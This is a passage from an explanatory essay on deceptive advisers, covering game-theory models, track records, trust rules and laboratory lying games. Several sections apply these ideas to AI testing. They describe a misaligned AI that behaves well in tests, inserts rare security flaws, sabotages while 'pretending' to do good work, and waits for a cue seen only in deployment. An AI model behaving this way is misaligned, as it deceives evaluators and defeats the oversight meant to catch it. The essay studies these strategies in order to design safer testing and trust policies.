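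Benabou and Laroque conclude that restricting trading by insiders may be necessary when honesty is hard to verify. Such a rule removes the adviser's reason to lie, so nobody has to distinguish lies from honest mistakes.

A patient deceiver may leave no evidence of its deception. Noor and Payró (2026), in *Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, model a predator approaching its prey through a forest that makes random noises. The prey can hear a step when the forest is silent, but not when it is noisy. If the prey thinks a predator is unlikely, there can be an equilibrium in which the predator steps only when the forest is noisy, so the prey hears exactly what it would hear if there were no predator. When the prey is more suspicious, the predator must sometimes step in silence too. In the equilibria that Noor and Payró study, this produces streaks of noise that become more likely to continue the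 longer they last.

They also apply the model to selling, where each noise is a favourable report about the product and the danger is a seller who might misrepresent it. An unsuspecting buyer may face a seller who invents nothing, lets the true favourable reports accumulate, and then asks for the sale.

### When honest advisers fear looking biased

Sobel assumes that a friend always tells the truth, as do Benabou and Laroque. Morris shows that a friend may have a reason to lie. He gives the Cold War example of a foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism.

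His model also applies to an investor deciding how much to put into a risky share. Her adviser's information is right three times in four. A friend wants her to invest the right amount, but a biased adviser wants to offload surplus stock. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely, and the biased adviser cares equally about this decision and the next one. On Morris's formulas, he then recommends buying whatever he knows. If a friend always reports honestly, the investor's belief changes as follows:

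| Advice | What the share does | Probability that the adviser is a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Rises | 43 per cent |
| Buy | Falls | 20 per cent |
| Don't buy | Either | 100 per cent |

An honest adviser who correctly recommends buying loses some of the listener's trust, because a biased adviser would have recommended it too. But the listener fully trusts an adviser who warns against buying, even wrongly, because a biased one would not have done so.

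A friend who expects the share to rise must therefore choose between helping her now and keeping her trust for later. He may lie purely for her sake, so that she will listen to him next time. With these numbers, he no longer always tells the truth once the next decision is more than about twelve times as important to him as this one. Morris proves that if the next decision is important enough, the current advice conveys no information. Friends say "don't buy" so often that the advice no longer distinguishes them from biased advisers.

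This problem arises because the investor knows which way a biased adviser would lean. In Sobel's model, an enemy only wants her to be wrong, so a friend loses nothing by giving an honest recommendation either way. Truthful advice is also possible if the adviser's information is perfect, or if he can prove afterwards what he knew.

Tracking an adviser's reputation thus has drawbacks as well as benefits. Biased advisers may moderate their advice and the advisee may learn whom to trust, but she may also lose honest advice that sounds biased. Morris finds that any of these effects can outweigh the others. The benefits outweigh the drawbacks when the current decision matters more to her than the next one, because an unbiased adviser will then tell the truth.

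### When advisees know only averages

The advisees in these models know how likely an enemy is to lie at each stage. In *A Theory of Deception*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2010) make the weaker assumption that people know only how others behave on average across a group of situations. This knowledge is correct but too coarse. Ettinger and Jehiel connect this to what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to underestimate how much behaviour depends on the situation.

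*Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005), an earlier version of the theory, illustrates the idea with the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven young kids. Their mother tells the kids to recognise the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. They turn him away twice, each time telling him how they recognised him. He softens his voice, whitens his feet with flour, and gets in. A soft voice and white feet are generally good evidence that a visitor is not a wolf, but they stop being evidence once the wolf knows the test.

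An adviser's record can fail in the same way. In the twenty-round game, suppose that one adviser in five is a friend, and the advisee knows that enemies lie in half of all rounds. She assumes that they are equally likely to lie in every round. After four true messages, she calculates the probability that her adviser is a friend as

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)⁴) = 0.8.

She therefore thinks the fifth message is 90 per cent likely to be true, because she expects even an enemy to tell the truth half the time. But if every enemy tells the truth for four rounds and lies in the fifth, the probability that she has a friend is still 20 per cent, and so is the probability that the fifth message is true. The enemies can still lie half the time on average, as she expected, by lying more often in the remaining fifteen rounds.

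This mistake also removes the limit on how many enemies wait, because the advisee no longer becomes more suspicious when more of them wait. Ettinger and Jehiel's later laboratory experiment supports the view that many people reason roughly this way.

The 2005 paper calculates how such reasoning changes the payoffs in the game between simple and cunning players described earlier, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Against an opponent who reasons coarsely, the cunning player earns 12 over two rounds, compared with about 7.8 if everyone is fully rational. The opponent loses 10 on average instead of about 7.8, and even the simple player earns slightly more than 7.8.

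### Starting with small stakes

As a precaution, an advisee can start with low-stakes decisions. The economist Joel Watson analysed this approach in 1999 for two parties who are unsure of each other's intentions. In the exploratory draft *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, Kreps (2018) studies a simpler case in which only one party is unsure. That party commits in advance to a schedule of stakes and will end the relationship if her partner ever treats her badly.

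An enemy therefore gets only one betrayal and has to decide when to use it. Suppose that for each unit at stake he gains *B* by betraying her and loses 1 by treating her well. He values a gain in the next round at a fraction *δ* of the same gain now, so a patient enemy has a *δ* close to 1. If the stake is *s* now and *s*′ in the next round, betraying her now gives him *Bs*. Waiting one round gives him −*s* + *δBs*′. He prefers to wait if

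*s*′/*s* > (1 + 1/*B*)/*δ*.

In the two-round example, *B* and *δ* are both 1, so the enemy can gain by waiting only if the second stake is more than double the first, and it was ten times as large. If the stakes grew by less than a factor of two per round, even a perfectly patient enemy would lie immediately, because he loses as much from each round of good advice as he would gain from a lie.

However, an enemy often loses very little by giving good advice. The innkeeper's guide loses nothing by giving correct directions at ordinary junctions. For such an enemy, *B* is in effect very large, and he waits whenever the stakes grow by a factor of more than 1/*δ* a round. If they grow by 20 per cent a round, enemies with a *δ* below 0.83 strike immediately, when they can do little damage. More patient enemies behave well until the stakes stop growing, then strike when the stakes are close to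 their maximum.

A slower schedule would expose more enemies, but it would also delay the benefits of working with an honest partner. If the stakes grow by 20 per cent a round, they take 13 rounds to grow tenfold. Exposing an enemy with a *δ* of 0.99 would mean limiting growth to about 1 per cent a round, and the same increase would take 232 rounds. Even that schedule would not expose the guide if he profits from a lie at only one junction, because he has no reason to lie at the others, whatever the stakes.

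The advisee must also keep to her schedule for raising the stakes. Once the impatient enemies have revealed themselves, she will want to speed up with the remaining partners, but an enemy who expects this has more reason to wait. Kreps acknowledges that readers may doubt she can resist, and suggests that an employer who deals with many workers might resist to protect a reputation for keeping her word.

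Stakes that rise quickly can help keep a biased party on good behaviour. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a repeated game in which the advisee may be the one with a hidden bias. The adviser stops giving useful information once the advisee acts on that bias, so larger future stakes give her a reason to restrain herself now. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes start lower and rise faster. An advisee who wants to expose a patient enemy early needs the opposite, stakes that start higher and rise more slowly.

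### Threatening never to listen again

Another remedy is to believe an adviser until he lies and then ignore him forever. If the relationship has no fixed end and both parties care enough about the future, this threat can keep the adviser completely honest in equilibrium. But Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, argue that the threat is not credible if the two can talk again after a lie.

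In one example, a salesperson wants to make a sale every time, and a customer wants to buy only high-quality goods. Two-thirds of the goods are of low quality. The salesperson gets 1 for each sale, and the customer gets 1 for each correct decision. If the salesperson is honest and the customer believes him, the salesperson averages 1/3 and the customer averages 1. If the customer punishes a lie by ignoring him and never buying, their averages fall to 0 and 2/3. Both would then gain by ending the punishment, but if the salesperson expects to be forgiven, he has little reason to be honest in the first place.

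The customer needs to punish the salesperson without leaving herself worse off than before the lie. She can't do this if honest advice was giving her the full payoff of 1. To keep getting 1, she must receive honest advice and believe it every time, but a salesperson she always believes can sell everything by lying.

The customer can find a workable punishment if she settles for less. Suppose the salesperson is always honest, but about a quarter of the time she buys regardless of what he says. To get honest advice, she has to buy some goods she knows to be bad. She averages 5/6, and he sells half the time instead of a third. If he lies, she spends a while refusing to buy half the time and believing him the other half. She still averages 5/6 if he is honest during the punishment, so she has no reason to end it early. Even if he lies, he can't sell more than half the time. Kivinen and Kuzmics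 show that the customer can average at most 5/6 when neither side can improve on the outcome without hurting the other.

The customer is tempted to forgive because the salesperson has a known bias and shares some of her interests. An enemy in Sobel's model shares none of the investor's interests, so once he has exposed himself, she loses nothing by ignoring him, and her threat to do so is fully credible. But the threat deters him only while he has more to gain from later rounds than from the present one, which is no longer true at the last large decision.

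## Theory of what a record can reveal, and how far to follow advice

An investor who has followed the same adviser for years has a record to study. When a record is long, Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in terms of odds. The odds that an adviser is honest, given some new evidence, are

odds before the evidence × (chance of the evidence if he is honest / chance of the evidence if he is deceptive).

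The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If honest guides give good directions at 99 per cent of ordinary junctions and hostile guides at 90 per cent, each good direction multiplies the odds by 1.1, and ten in a row multiply them by about 2.6. The innkeeper's guide is as reliable as an honest one at ordinary junctions, so the ratio is 1 and no number of good directions there changes the odds.

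In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proved a version of this for AI systems under test. If two hypotheses about a system predict the same probabilities for everything a tester can observe, no rule for interpreting the results can tell them apart better than chance. More results of the same kind don't help. A wider range of tests rules out some hypotheses but leaves others that make the same predictions for every test and differ outside the tests.

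The proof is short because the theorem assumes the most contentious part, that some possible system behaves like a safe one in every tested situation and differently in others. The theorem does not show that any particular system is like this, or how common such systems are. Santos-Grueiro also shows that a system can behave differently in tests and in real use only to the extent that it has information distinguishing the two. In one example, a robot has to get past lava, and the bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the real ones. A robot that takes a dangerous shortcut whenever guardrails are sparse passes every test.

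### A thousand clean tests

The same clean record can support very different conclusions, depending on how we assume a misaligned system would behave. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that has built an AI system to write software. The company thinks there is an even chance that the system is misaligned and prefers to write code with security flaws. It runs 1,000 tests and releases the system only if all of them are clean. The last column below applies Bayes' rule to three assumptions about a misaligned system's behaviour.

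| Behaviour of a misaligned system | Chance of passing every test | Probability that a system that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts flaws at random in 1 per cent of tasks | 0.004 per cent | 0.004 per cent |
| Cannot recognise tests and chooses its best rate of flaws | 37 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Recognises tests and behaves well in them | 100 per cent | 50 per cent |

In the middle row, the system has to insert flaws at the same rate in tests and real work. A higher rate does more damage after release but makes release less likely. Its best compromise is a flaw in about one task in 1,000. If it passes the tests, it inserts about ten flaws in the 10,000 real tasks that follow, compared with 100 in the first row and as many as 10,000 in the last.

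### What 300 clean rounds establish

A standard statistical bound avoids the question of motive. If an adviser fails in a fraction *f* of rounds, and each round is independent of the others, the chance of *n* clean rounds in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *f* gives

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this limit for harmful side effects in small groups of patients. For 300 clean rounds the limit is 0.99 per cent, and dividing 3 by the number of rounds gives nearly the same answer. An adviser who failed in 1 per cent of rounds or more would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing such a record, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. That confidence level is not the probability that the adviser is honest.

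The calculation assumes that every round carries the same chance of failure. That may be reasonable for patients, who don't choose which of them will have the side effect, but an adviser may choose when to fail. From three hundred good directions at ordinary junctions, we can put an upper limit on how often the guide fails at such junctions, but we can't infer what he will do at the one that leads to the inn.

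The bound can mislead even when the record is a fair sample of all rounds. If one junction in 1,000 is critical and the guide lies only there, he has a 74 per cent chance of a clean record over 300 junctions. His failure rate is 0.1 per cent, so the bound is correct, but it covers only how often he fails. A traveller also needs to know how much harm a failure would do.

Old evidence loses value when conditions change, even without deception. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) estimates this loss for self-driving vehicles. In its numerical example, 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old setting could replace only about 120 in the new one, although the new setting had fewer adverse scenarios. A deceptive adviser, unlike a vehicle, can deliberately save its failures for the new setting, so its old record could be worth nothing.

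### Equal error rates with unequal costs

Counting errors can hide a deceptive adviser even after he has done great damage. Suppose an investor makes 100 decisions with an adviser's help. A mistake costs her 1 in 95 of them and 100 in the other five. An honest adviser errs at random 5 per cent of the time, so his expected cost to her is

0.05 × (95 × 1 + 5 × 100) = 29.75.

The deceiver gives wrong advice only in the five high-stakes rounds, and the agent loses 500 as a result. The deceiver and the honest adviser are both right 95 per cent of the time, so the agent cannot tell them apart by overall accuracy.

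Sorting the errors by stakes can distinguish the deceiver from an honest adviser. An honest adviser errs in one high-stakes round in 20, while this deceiver errs in all of them, so the first high-stakes error multiplies the odds of deception by 20. If she began with even odds, she should now be 95 per cent sure that he is a deceiver. By then she has lost 100, more than three times what she would expect to lose with an honest adviser over all 100 rounds. If she dismisses him now, she avoids losing another 400.

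She may need to see more than one serious failure to identify a deceiver if deceivers are rare. If only one adviser in 100 is a deceiver, the first such failure raises the probability that hers is a deceiver to 17 per cent, and the second raises it to 80 per cent.

An adviser's record provides some evidence even before the first high-stakes round, because honest advisers sometimes err in low-stakes rounds and this deceiver never does. A perfect record in those rounds therefore slightly favours deception, and twenty correct recommendations in a row favour it by 2.8 to 1. The deceiver can remove this clue by deliberately erring in 5 per cent of low-stakes rounds, which keeps the likelihood ratio at exactly 1 after every such round, whatever the result.

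A more careful deceiver could mislead her in only one of the five costly rounds. An honest adviser errs in exactly one of the five about 20 per cent of the time, so seeing this pattern multiplies the odds of deception by only about 5. Kovařík and colleagues take the idea further by giving the AI system a third option besides honest work and obvious sabotage. They call it pretending, which means doing harm that the tester cannot distinguish from good work. A misaligned system then never chooses honest work, because pretending serves it better and is no riskier.

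### Limiting the influence of extreme advice

If the advisee cannot tell from the record what kind of adviser she has, she must still decide how far to follow his advice. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) derives the best rule for someone who wants to guard against the worst a misaligned adviser could do.

In their model, the adviser is aligned with probability *α* and then truthfully reports how likely he thinks each possible state of the world is. Otherwise he is misaligned and can report anything. The advisee chooses a rule for responding to reports that maximises

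*α* × (her expected payoff from truthful reports) + (1 − *α*) × (her expected payoff from the most harmful reports possible under that rule).

She is therefore pessimistic about what a misaligned adviser would do, but not about how likely she is to have one.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the agent's best rule for following advice always involves a trust region, a set of reports that she takes at face value. If the adviser's report falls outside this region, she acts as if he had made the closest report inside it, with closeness measured by how much the difference matters to her payoff. When there are only two possible states, the region is a range of probabilities around her prior.

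An investor thinks a venture is equally likely to succeed or fail. Ideally, she would invest all her savings if it will succeed and nothing if it will fail, and her loss is the square of the gap between the share she invests and this ideal. To minimise her expected loss, she invests a share equal to the probability she assigns to success. Her adviser's estimate of that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and there is a 75 per cent chance that he is aligned. Dworczak and Smolin's formula implies that she should trust reports between about 36 and 64 per cent. She therefore invests 55 per cent of her savings if he reports 55, but only about 64 per cent if he reports 95.

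To see where the 64 comes from, imagine 1,000 such advisers, of whom 750 are aligned. About 270 of the aligned ones have an estimate above 64 per cent, and their average is 82. Among the 250 misaligned advisers, the 125 who think failure more likely than success want her to invest too much, so they also send high reports. Their true estimates average 25 per cent. The average across both groups is

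(270 × 82 + 125 × 25) / 395 = 64 per cent.

In equilibrium, the misaligned advisers spread their high reports so that this average holds for each report. Misaligned advisers do more damage with extreme reports, so only aligned advisers send moderate ones, and the agent can take those at face value.

If she invested 95 per cent whenever she heard "95", a misaligned adviser who expected failure could make her lose almost everything. Capping her response at 64 costs her something when the adviser is honest and very confident, but it limits the damage when he is not honest. The range widens as alignment becomes more likely:

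| Probability that the adviser is aligned | Reports she takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 45 to 55 per cent |
| 0.75 | 36 to 64 per cent |
| 0.9 | 24 to 76 per cent |
| 0.99 | 8 to 92 per cent |

Even an investor who is 99 per cent sure of her adviser should treat his certainty as 92 per cent. In this model, the adviser can convey moderate advice exactly and only extreme advice loses detail, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model a known bias makes all advice vague.

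Dworczak and Smolin suggest applying the rule to an AI system that estimates the probability that a scan shows cancer. Doctors would use intermediate estimates without adjusting them. They would treat an almost certain estimate as strong evidence, but would want a further test or a second opinion before acting as if it were conclusive.

### How likely alignment must be

With two possible states, advice is worthless in the worst case unless the adviser is more likely than not to be aligned. Suppose a traveller has no idea which of two paths leads to town, and the guide is aligned with probability 0.4. If misaligned guides lie five times in six, the recommendation is wrong half the time (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5), and the traveller learns nothing from it. If they always lied, the traveller could do better than chance by taking the other path.

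A misaligned guide finds it harder to cancel out honest advice when there are more possibilities. Suppose there are ten equally likely paths and the guide knows which is right. If guides are aligned with probability 0.2, the path they name is right at least 20 per cent of the time, whatever the misaligned ones do, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With *N* states, the probability of alignment above which advice is worth following ranges from 1/*N* to 1/2, depending on what the guide knows.

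This result holds only if the advisee has enough different actions to use the information. If she can only say yes or no, the threshold is at least one half, however many states there are, and may be much higher.

Consider a patient deciding whether to have an operation, with no information of her own about whether it would help. Averaged over all patients like her, the cases in which it helps contribute a gain of 3, and the cases in which it harms contribute a loss of 1. If she ignores the adviser and has the operation, her expected payoff is 3 − 1 = 2. If she follows an aligned adviser who knows which case is hers, she has the operation only when it helps, and her expected payoff is 3. A misaligned adviser recommends it only when it harms, which gives her −1. Following is better than ignoring him if

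3*α* − (1 − *α*) > 2, which means *α* > 0.75.

In Dworczak and Smolin's general formula, the threshold is the larger of the gain and the loss, divided by their sum. Here that is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. If the gain were 99 and the loss 1, the threshold would be 0.99, because the patient would do so well without advice that even a small risk of sabotage would outweigh what the adviser could add.

When an agent has only two actions to choose from, she should usually follow all of her adviser's recommendations or none. If she starts out 70 per cent sure that he is aligned, and a misaligned adviser would have built up the same record, a thousand good recommendations should leave her 70 per cent sure, and she should still ignore him.

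The model assumes that she knows *α* and how often an honest adviser would make each possible report. It also assumes that an aligned adviser always reports truthfully, so it excludes Morris's honest adviser, who shades his advice to protect his reputation.

### Choosing what the adviser gets to see

An advisee can also protect herself by limiting the information she gives the adviser. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a hospital that asks an AI system which patients need a treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital knows what share of patients need the treatment, but not how that need relates to other facts about them, such as their diet. It chooses which of these facts to show the system, and the system reports how they relate to the need for treatment.

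A false report can pass a check against existing data. Suppose 40 per cent of a hospital's patients need treatment, and these are exactly the patients who have a certain attribute. A misaligned system reports that nobody with the attribute needs treatment, while two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report matches the overall rate the hospital already knows. The hospital then treats the 60 per cent without the attribute, none of whom need it.

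The hospital can limit the damage by showing the system only an attribute that few patients have. If 30 per cent of patients need treatment and 10 per cent have the attribute, a misaligned system can cause at most that 10 per cent to be treated unnecessarily. To get the other 90 per cent treated, the system would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. That would be at least 45 per cent of all patients, and the hospital knows that only 30 per cent need it. However, an aligned system can also identify at most 10 per cent of patients for treatment, so the best outcome worsens by as much as the worst outcome improves.

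How much to reveal depends on the probability of misalignment, which Fudenberg and Liang use as the weight on the worst case. When 40 per cent of patients need treatment, their results imply three policies:

| Probability of misalignment | Share of patients the attribute should pick out | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 40 per cent | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | Just under 20 per cent | About 0.2 | About −0.2 |
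| Above 1/2 | None | 0 | 0 |

The middle policy exists because close to half of patients need treatment, which gives a misaligned system more ways to lie. If fewer than a third or more than two-thirds needed it, the hospital would do best to switch directly from full trust to none at a probability of one half. It would choose a policy in between only if it had a fixed limit on how much harm it could accept.

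The hospital needs reliable past data for each group of patients and a probability of misalignment. The best and worst cases also assume that the attribute is as useful as possible to the system, for good or for harm. If diet has little to do with the need for treatment, an aligned system will achieve less than the table suggests.

### Tests that look like real tasks

One can also try to make a misaligned adviser reveal itself, instead of limiting its influence. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses tests that an AI system cannot distinguish from real work. The system also remembers nothing between tasks, which a company can arrange by running a fresh copy for each task.

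A misaligned system now faces a dilemma. If it always does harm, it fails the tests and never gets a real task. If it always behaves well, it gets the real task but gains nothing it wants from it. Say that doing harm in the real task is worth 9 to it, behaving well there costs it 1, and never getting the task is worth 0. If the company requires a perfect score in *N* tests, the system's best plan is to behave well in each task with probability

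*N*/(*N* + 1) × 9/10.

With ten tests, the system behaves well 82 per cent of the time and has a 13 per cent chance of passing them all. With 50 tests, it behaves well 88 per cent of the time, but its chance of passing them all falls to 0.2 per cent. Enough tests will almost certainly expose it.

In Kovařík and colleagues' example, more tests did not have this effect because the misaligned system lost nothing by doing honest work. It made its flaws rarer when it expected more tests, so its chance of passing stayed close to 37 per cent. Additional tests reduced the harm it did after release but did not make it easier to catch.

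Chen and colleagues prove that the method can work even when there are some clues about which tasks are real. Enough tests will still expose a misaligned system if every clue it might see in real work also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. The method fails if some clue appears only in real work, because a misaligned system can behave perfectly until it sees that clue, no matter how many tests it is given. The innkeeper's guide has such a clue, because he can see on his map which junction leads to the inn.

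If the system can remember and count its tasks, the company can still keep it from knowing which task is real by choosing the number of tests at random. But the company must then commit to going ahead with the real task after that number of tests, even if it knows that a misaligned system would do harm at that point. Without this commitment, the tests are useless, because a misaligned system will behave well as long as it might still be in a test, and a clean record leaves the probability of misalignment unchanged.

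Chen and colleagues assume that the company knows the initial probability of misalignment and what a misaligned system stands to gain or lose. They also assume that the company can simulate the task and judge the result perfectly, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic for valuable work that involves long-term planning. The tasks in which a betrayal would do the most harm may also be the hardest to simulate convincingly.

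### Where the probability of alignment comes from

All three models take the probability that the adviser is aligned as given, but the adviser's record may not reveal it. An estimate may have to come from other evidence, such as who pays the adviser, how often similar advisers have turned out to be deceptive, or, for an AI system, its internal workings.

An error in this estimate can easily lose an agent more than it expected to gain by following the advice. Suppose the patient considering an operation thinks her adviser is aligned with probability 0.8. She then expects 4 × 0.8 − 1 = 2.2 from following him, which is 0.2 more than the 2 she would get by ignoring him. If the true probability is 0.6, following him gives her an expected 1.4, which is 0.6 less than ignoring him.

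The probability may also be too crude a measure, since it divides advisers into those who want exactly what the advisee wants and those who might do anything. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat an AI system's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and the range of actions open to it as separate uncertainties. They prove that handing over every kind of decision is rational only if the system's values are almost perfectly aligned with one's own. Handing over one kind of decision can make sense despite considerable misalignment, if the system is much better at it. People already do this with financial advisers, whose interests conflict with theirs over fees. But deciding whether to do so requires some idea of how the adviser's interests differ from one's own in that kind of decision, which a deceptive adviser will try to conceal.

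## Laboratory games between people

The theory so far mostly assumes that advisers lie when they benefit from it and that advisees take this into account. These assumptions are hard to check in ordinary life because nobody can directly observe an adviser's bias or private information. Experimenters can set the bias and the information themselves and then count the lies.

### Lying to a stranger once

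In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) devised one of the most widely copied games. Two anonymous players face two options. The adviser sees what each option pays both players and sends the advisee one message naming the option that supposedly pays the advisee more. The advisee, who sees no payoffs, then picks an option. A later study, *Is there a link between endowment inequality and deception?*, used the same design and had each pair play only once, so that neither player could build a reputation or return a favour.

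According to Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg's *Deception* (2013), Gneezy's subjects lied mainly when they stood to gain a lot or when the lie cost the other person little. An adviser who cared only about money and expected the advisee to follow the message would lie whenever this raised his own payoff. A fixed dislike of lying can't explain the subjects' behavior either, because someone with such a dislike would weigh it against his own gain and ignore the other person's loss. Battigalli and colleagues argue that guilt can explain it.

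Several later experiments with games of this kind also found more lying when the adviser had more to gain, as *Incentives and cheating* notes. A betrayal at a critical moment usually brings the adviser a large gain and the advisee a large loss, so Gneezy's pattern alone is not enough to predict whether people would commit one.

Counting false messages also misses some attempts to deceive. With only two options, an adviser who expects the advisee to do the opposite of what he says can deceive by telling the truth, as General Kongming did with his campfires. The economist Matthias Sutter drew attention to this in *Deception Through Telling the Truth?!* (2009). To detect it, an experimenter has to know what the adviser expected. In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, advisers played 90 such games with different payoffs and after each message stated which option they thought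 the advisee would pick. The experimenter can then count a true message as an attempt to deceive if the adviser expected the advisee to reject it and would gain from the rejection. *Punishing liars* instead added a third option that was bad for both players. An advisee who distrusts the message then has two other options to choose from, so the adviser can't reliably steer the choice by telling the truth.

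Advisers can also choose how much to exaggerate. In the investment game in Beck's *Lying and Mistrust in the Continuous Deception Game* (2020), only the adviser knew the best amount to invest, and he profited if the investor put in too much. Advisers overstated the amount by about 148 per cent on average, while investors suspected an overstatement of only 56 per cent. Few advisers told the biggest lie available, as they correctly expected investors to be disproportionately suspicious of very large claims.

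### More honesty and more trust than equilibrium predicts

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's model of advice from an adviser with a known bias. The adviser saw a secret number, which was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent a message about it. The advisee then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. She earned the most by matching the secret number, and he earned the most if she overshot it by his bias *d*. If the secret number was *s* and she chose *a*, the payoffs in points were

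advisee: 110 − 10 × |*s* − *a*|^1.4

adviser: 110 − 10 × |*s* + *d* − *a*|^1.4.

The main sessions had 92 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. They swapped roles at random and never met the same partner twice. Everyone knew the payoffs, including the bias.

In the table below, a correlation of 1 means that one quantity follows the other perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Each cell gives the prediction of the most informative equilibrium, followed by what Cai and Wang observed.

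| Bias | Secret number and message | Message and choice | Secret number and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

Consistent with the theory, a larger bias made messages less informative and advisees less trusting. But for every bias above the smallest, advisers revealed more and advisees relied on them more than they would in equilibrium, a pattern economists call over-communication.

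The extra trust did not help advisees when the bias was large. At a bias of 4, they averaged 65.8 points, but they would have averaged about 71.6 if they had ignored every message and always chosen 5. The advisers earned 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5.

The messages contained usable information, so ignoring them was not the best policy either. When an adviser with a bias of 4 said "5", the secret number averaged 3.25, and 44 per cent of the time it was 1. On Cai and Wang's figures, an advisee who trusted the message and chose 5 would have earned about 70 points on average, and one who chose 3 about 80.

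Cai and Wang attribute the results to differences in how far ahead people think. Some advisers told the truth, and some advisees believed them. More sophisticated advisers added their bias to the number, more sophisticated advisees subtracted it, and so on. About three-quarters of the participants fitted one of these types. Practice didn't help much, and behaviour showed no clear trend even over 31 rounds.

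Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar over-communication among Taiwanese participants. Over-communication also doesn't depend on making people send numbers. When advisers could write freely in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, they still exaggerated and still revealed more than equilibrium predicts. Both sides did better with free text, but advisers gained more than advisees.

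*Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) found that adding a second adviser did not restore honesty. In the experiment, two advisers sent messages at the same time, and each had preferences that neither the advisee nor the other adviser knew exactly. Both advisers exaggerated, and did so more over time. In theory, consulting two advisers helps only if the advisee knows their biases, and these advisees did not.

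### Recommending one of two products

Salespeople usually recommend a product without reporting a number, and their customers can walk away. Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, ran a game with both features with 80 business students at Indiana University. An adviser knew which of two projects, A or B, was better. The better one was normally worth $10 to the client and the other nothing. The client could instead take an outside offer worth anything from $0 to $10, and then the adviser got nothing. Each client met ten different advisers under each of four sets of rules.

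Under the first set of rules, advisers earned $8 whichever project the client chose. Under the second, they earned $10 for A and $5 for B, and clients knew this. Under the third, each adviser was equally likely to have either payment scheme, and clients could not tell which. Under the fourth, payments were equal again, but B was worth at most $5 to the client, so clients leaned towards A from the start. The table gives percentages for the last five rounds under each set of rules. A false claim for A means recommending A when B was better.

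| Adviser's pay | False claims for A | False claims for B | Clients accepting A | Clients accepting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11 | 10 | 81 | 76 |
| Higher for A, and clients know | 41 | 13 | 45 | 77 |
| Higher for A, but clients are unsure | 56 | 19 | 52 | 72 |
| Equal, but clients are unsure | 13 | 51 | 52 | 72 |
| Equal, but clients prefer A | 62 | 3 | 58 | 45 |

The two rows in which clients are unsure have the same acceptance rates because clients could not tell those advisers apart. Advisers with equal payments recommended B about half the time when A was the better project. Their only reason to favour B was that clients were suspicious of A. Morris predicted this kind of dishonesty in advisers who fear looking biased. Clients didn't seem to anticipate it. Given how often advisers lied, clients should have accepted B 66 per cent of the time, but they did so 72 per cent of the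 time.

When clients knew about the bias, they made the opposite mistake and were too suspicious. A recommendation of A was right 68 per cent of the time, so they should have followed it whenever the outside offer was below $6.80. They followed it in only 45 per cent of cases, perhaps because they disliked risk.

Clients still gained from listening to their advisers. Over four paid rounds, the choices clients made were worth $27.42 on average, compared with $20 for always taking the outside offer and $30.06 for the best use of the advice. When lying was profitable for advisers, seven of the 40 lied at least 80 per cent of the time, and eight lied less than 20 per cent of the time.

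Every group played under the four sets of rules in the same order, so practice may explain some of the differences. Chung and Harbaugh treat each of the four sessions as a single observation, because participants within a session influence one another. With only four observations, they can't be sure that clients in general overlook the dishonesty of unbiased advisers.

### Telling the truth until the round that counts

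None of these games let an adviser earn one person's trust and then abuse it. Ettinger and Jehiel tested this with 417 participants in Paris, mostly students, who played versions of their twenty-round game. The fifth round was decisive and usually counted five times as much as any other. The right answer was either 0 or 1, and the scoring rule rewarded the advisee for giving her honest estimate of it, so the distance between her estimate and the adviser's message shows how likely she thought a lie was.

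In the main version, each session had eight human advisers and two machines that always told the truth. The human advisers earned more the further the advisee's number was from the right answer. Advisees knew that one adviser in five was a truthful machine and that the human advisers lied about half the time on average. They did not know that the human advisers profited from advisees' mistakes. Each human adviser had a quota of nine to eleven lies over the twenty rounds, which kept the stated average accurate.

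About 28 per cent of the human advisers told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, twice the 14 per cent predicted in equilibrium. Over the first five rounds, these advisers earned 361 points on average, while those who lied earlier earned 292. In equilibrium, the two groups would have earned the same.

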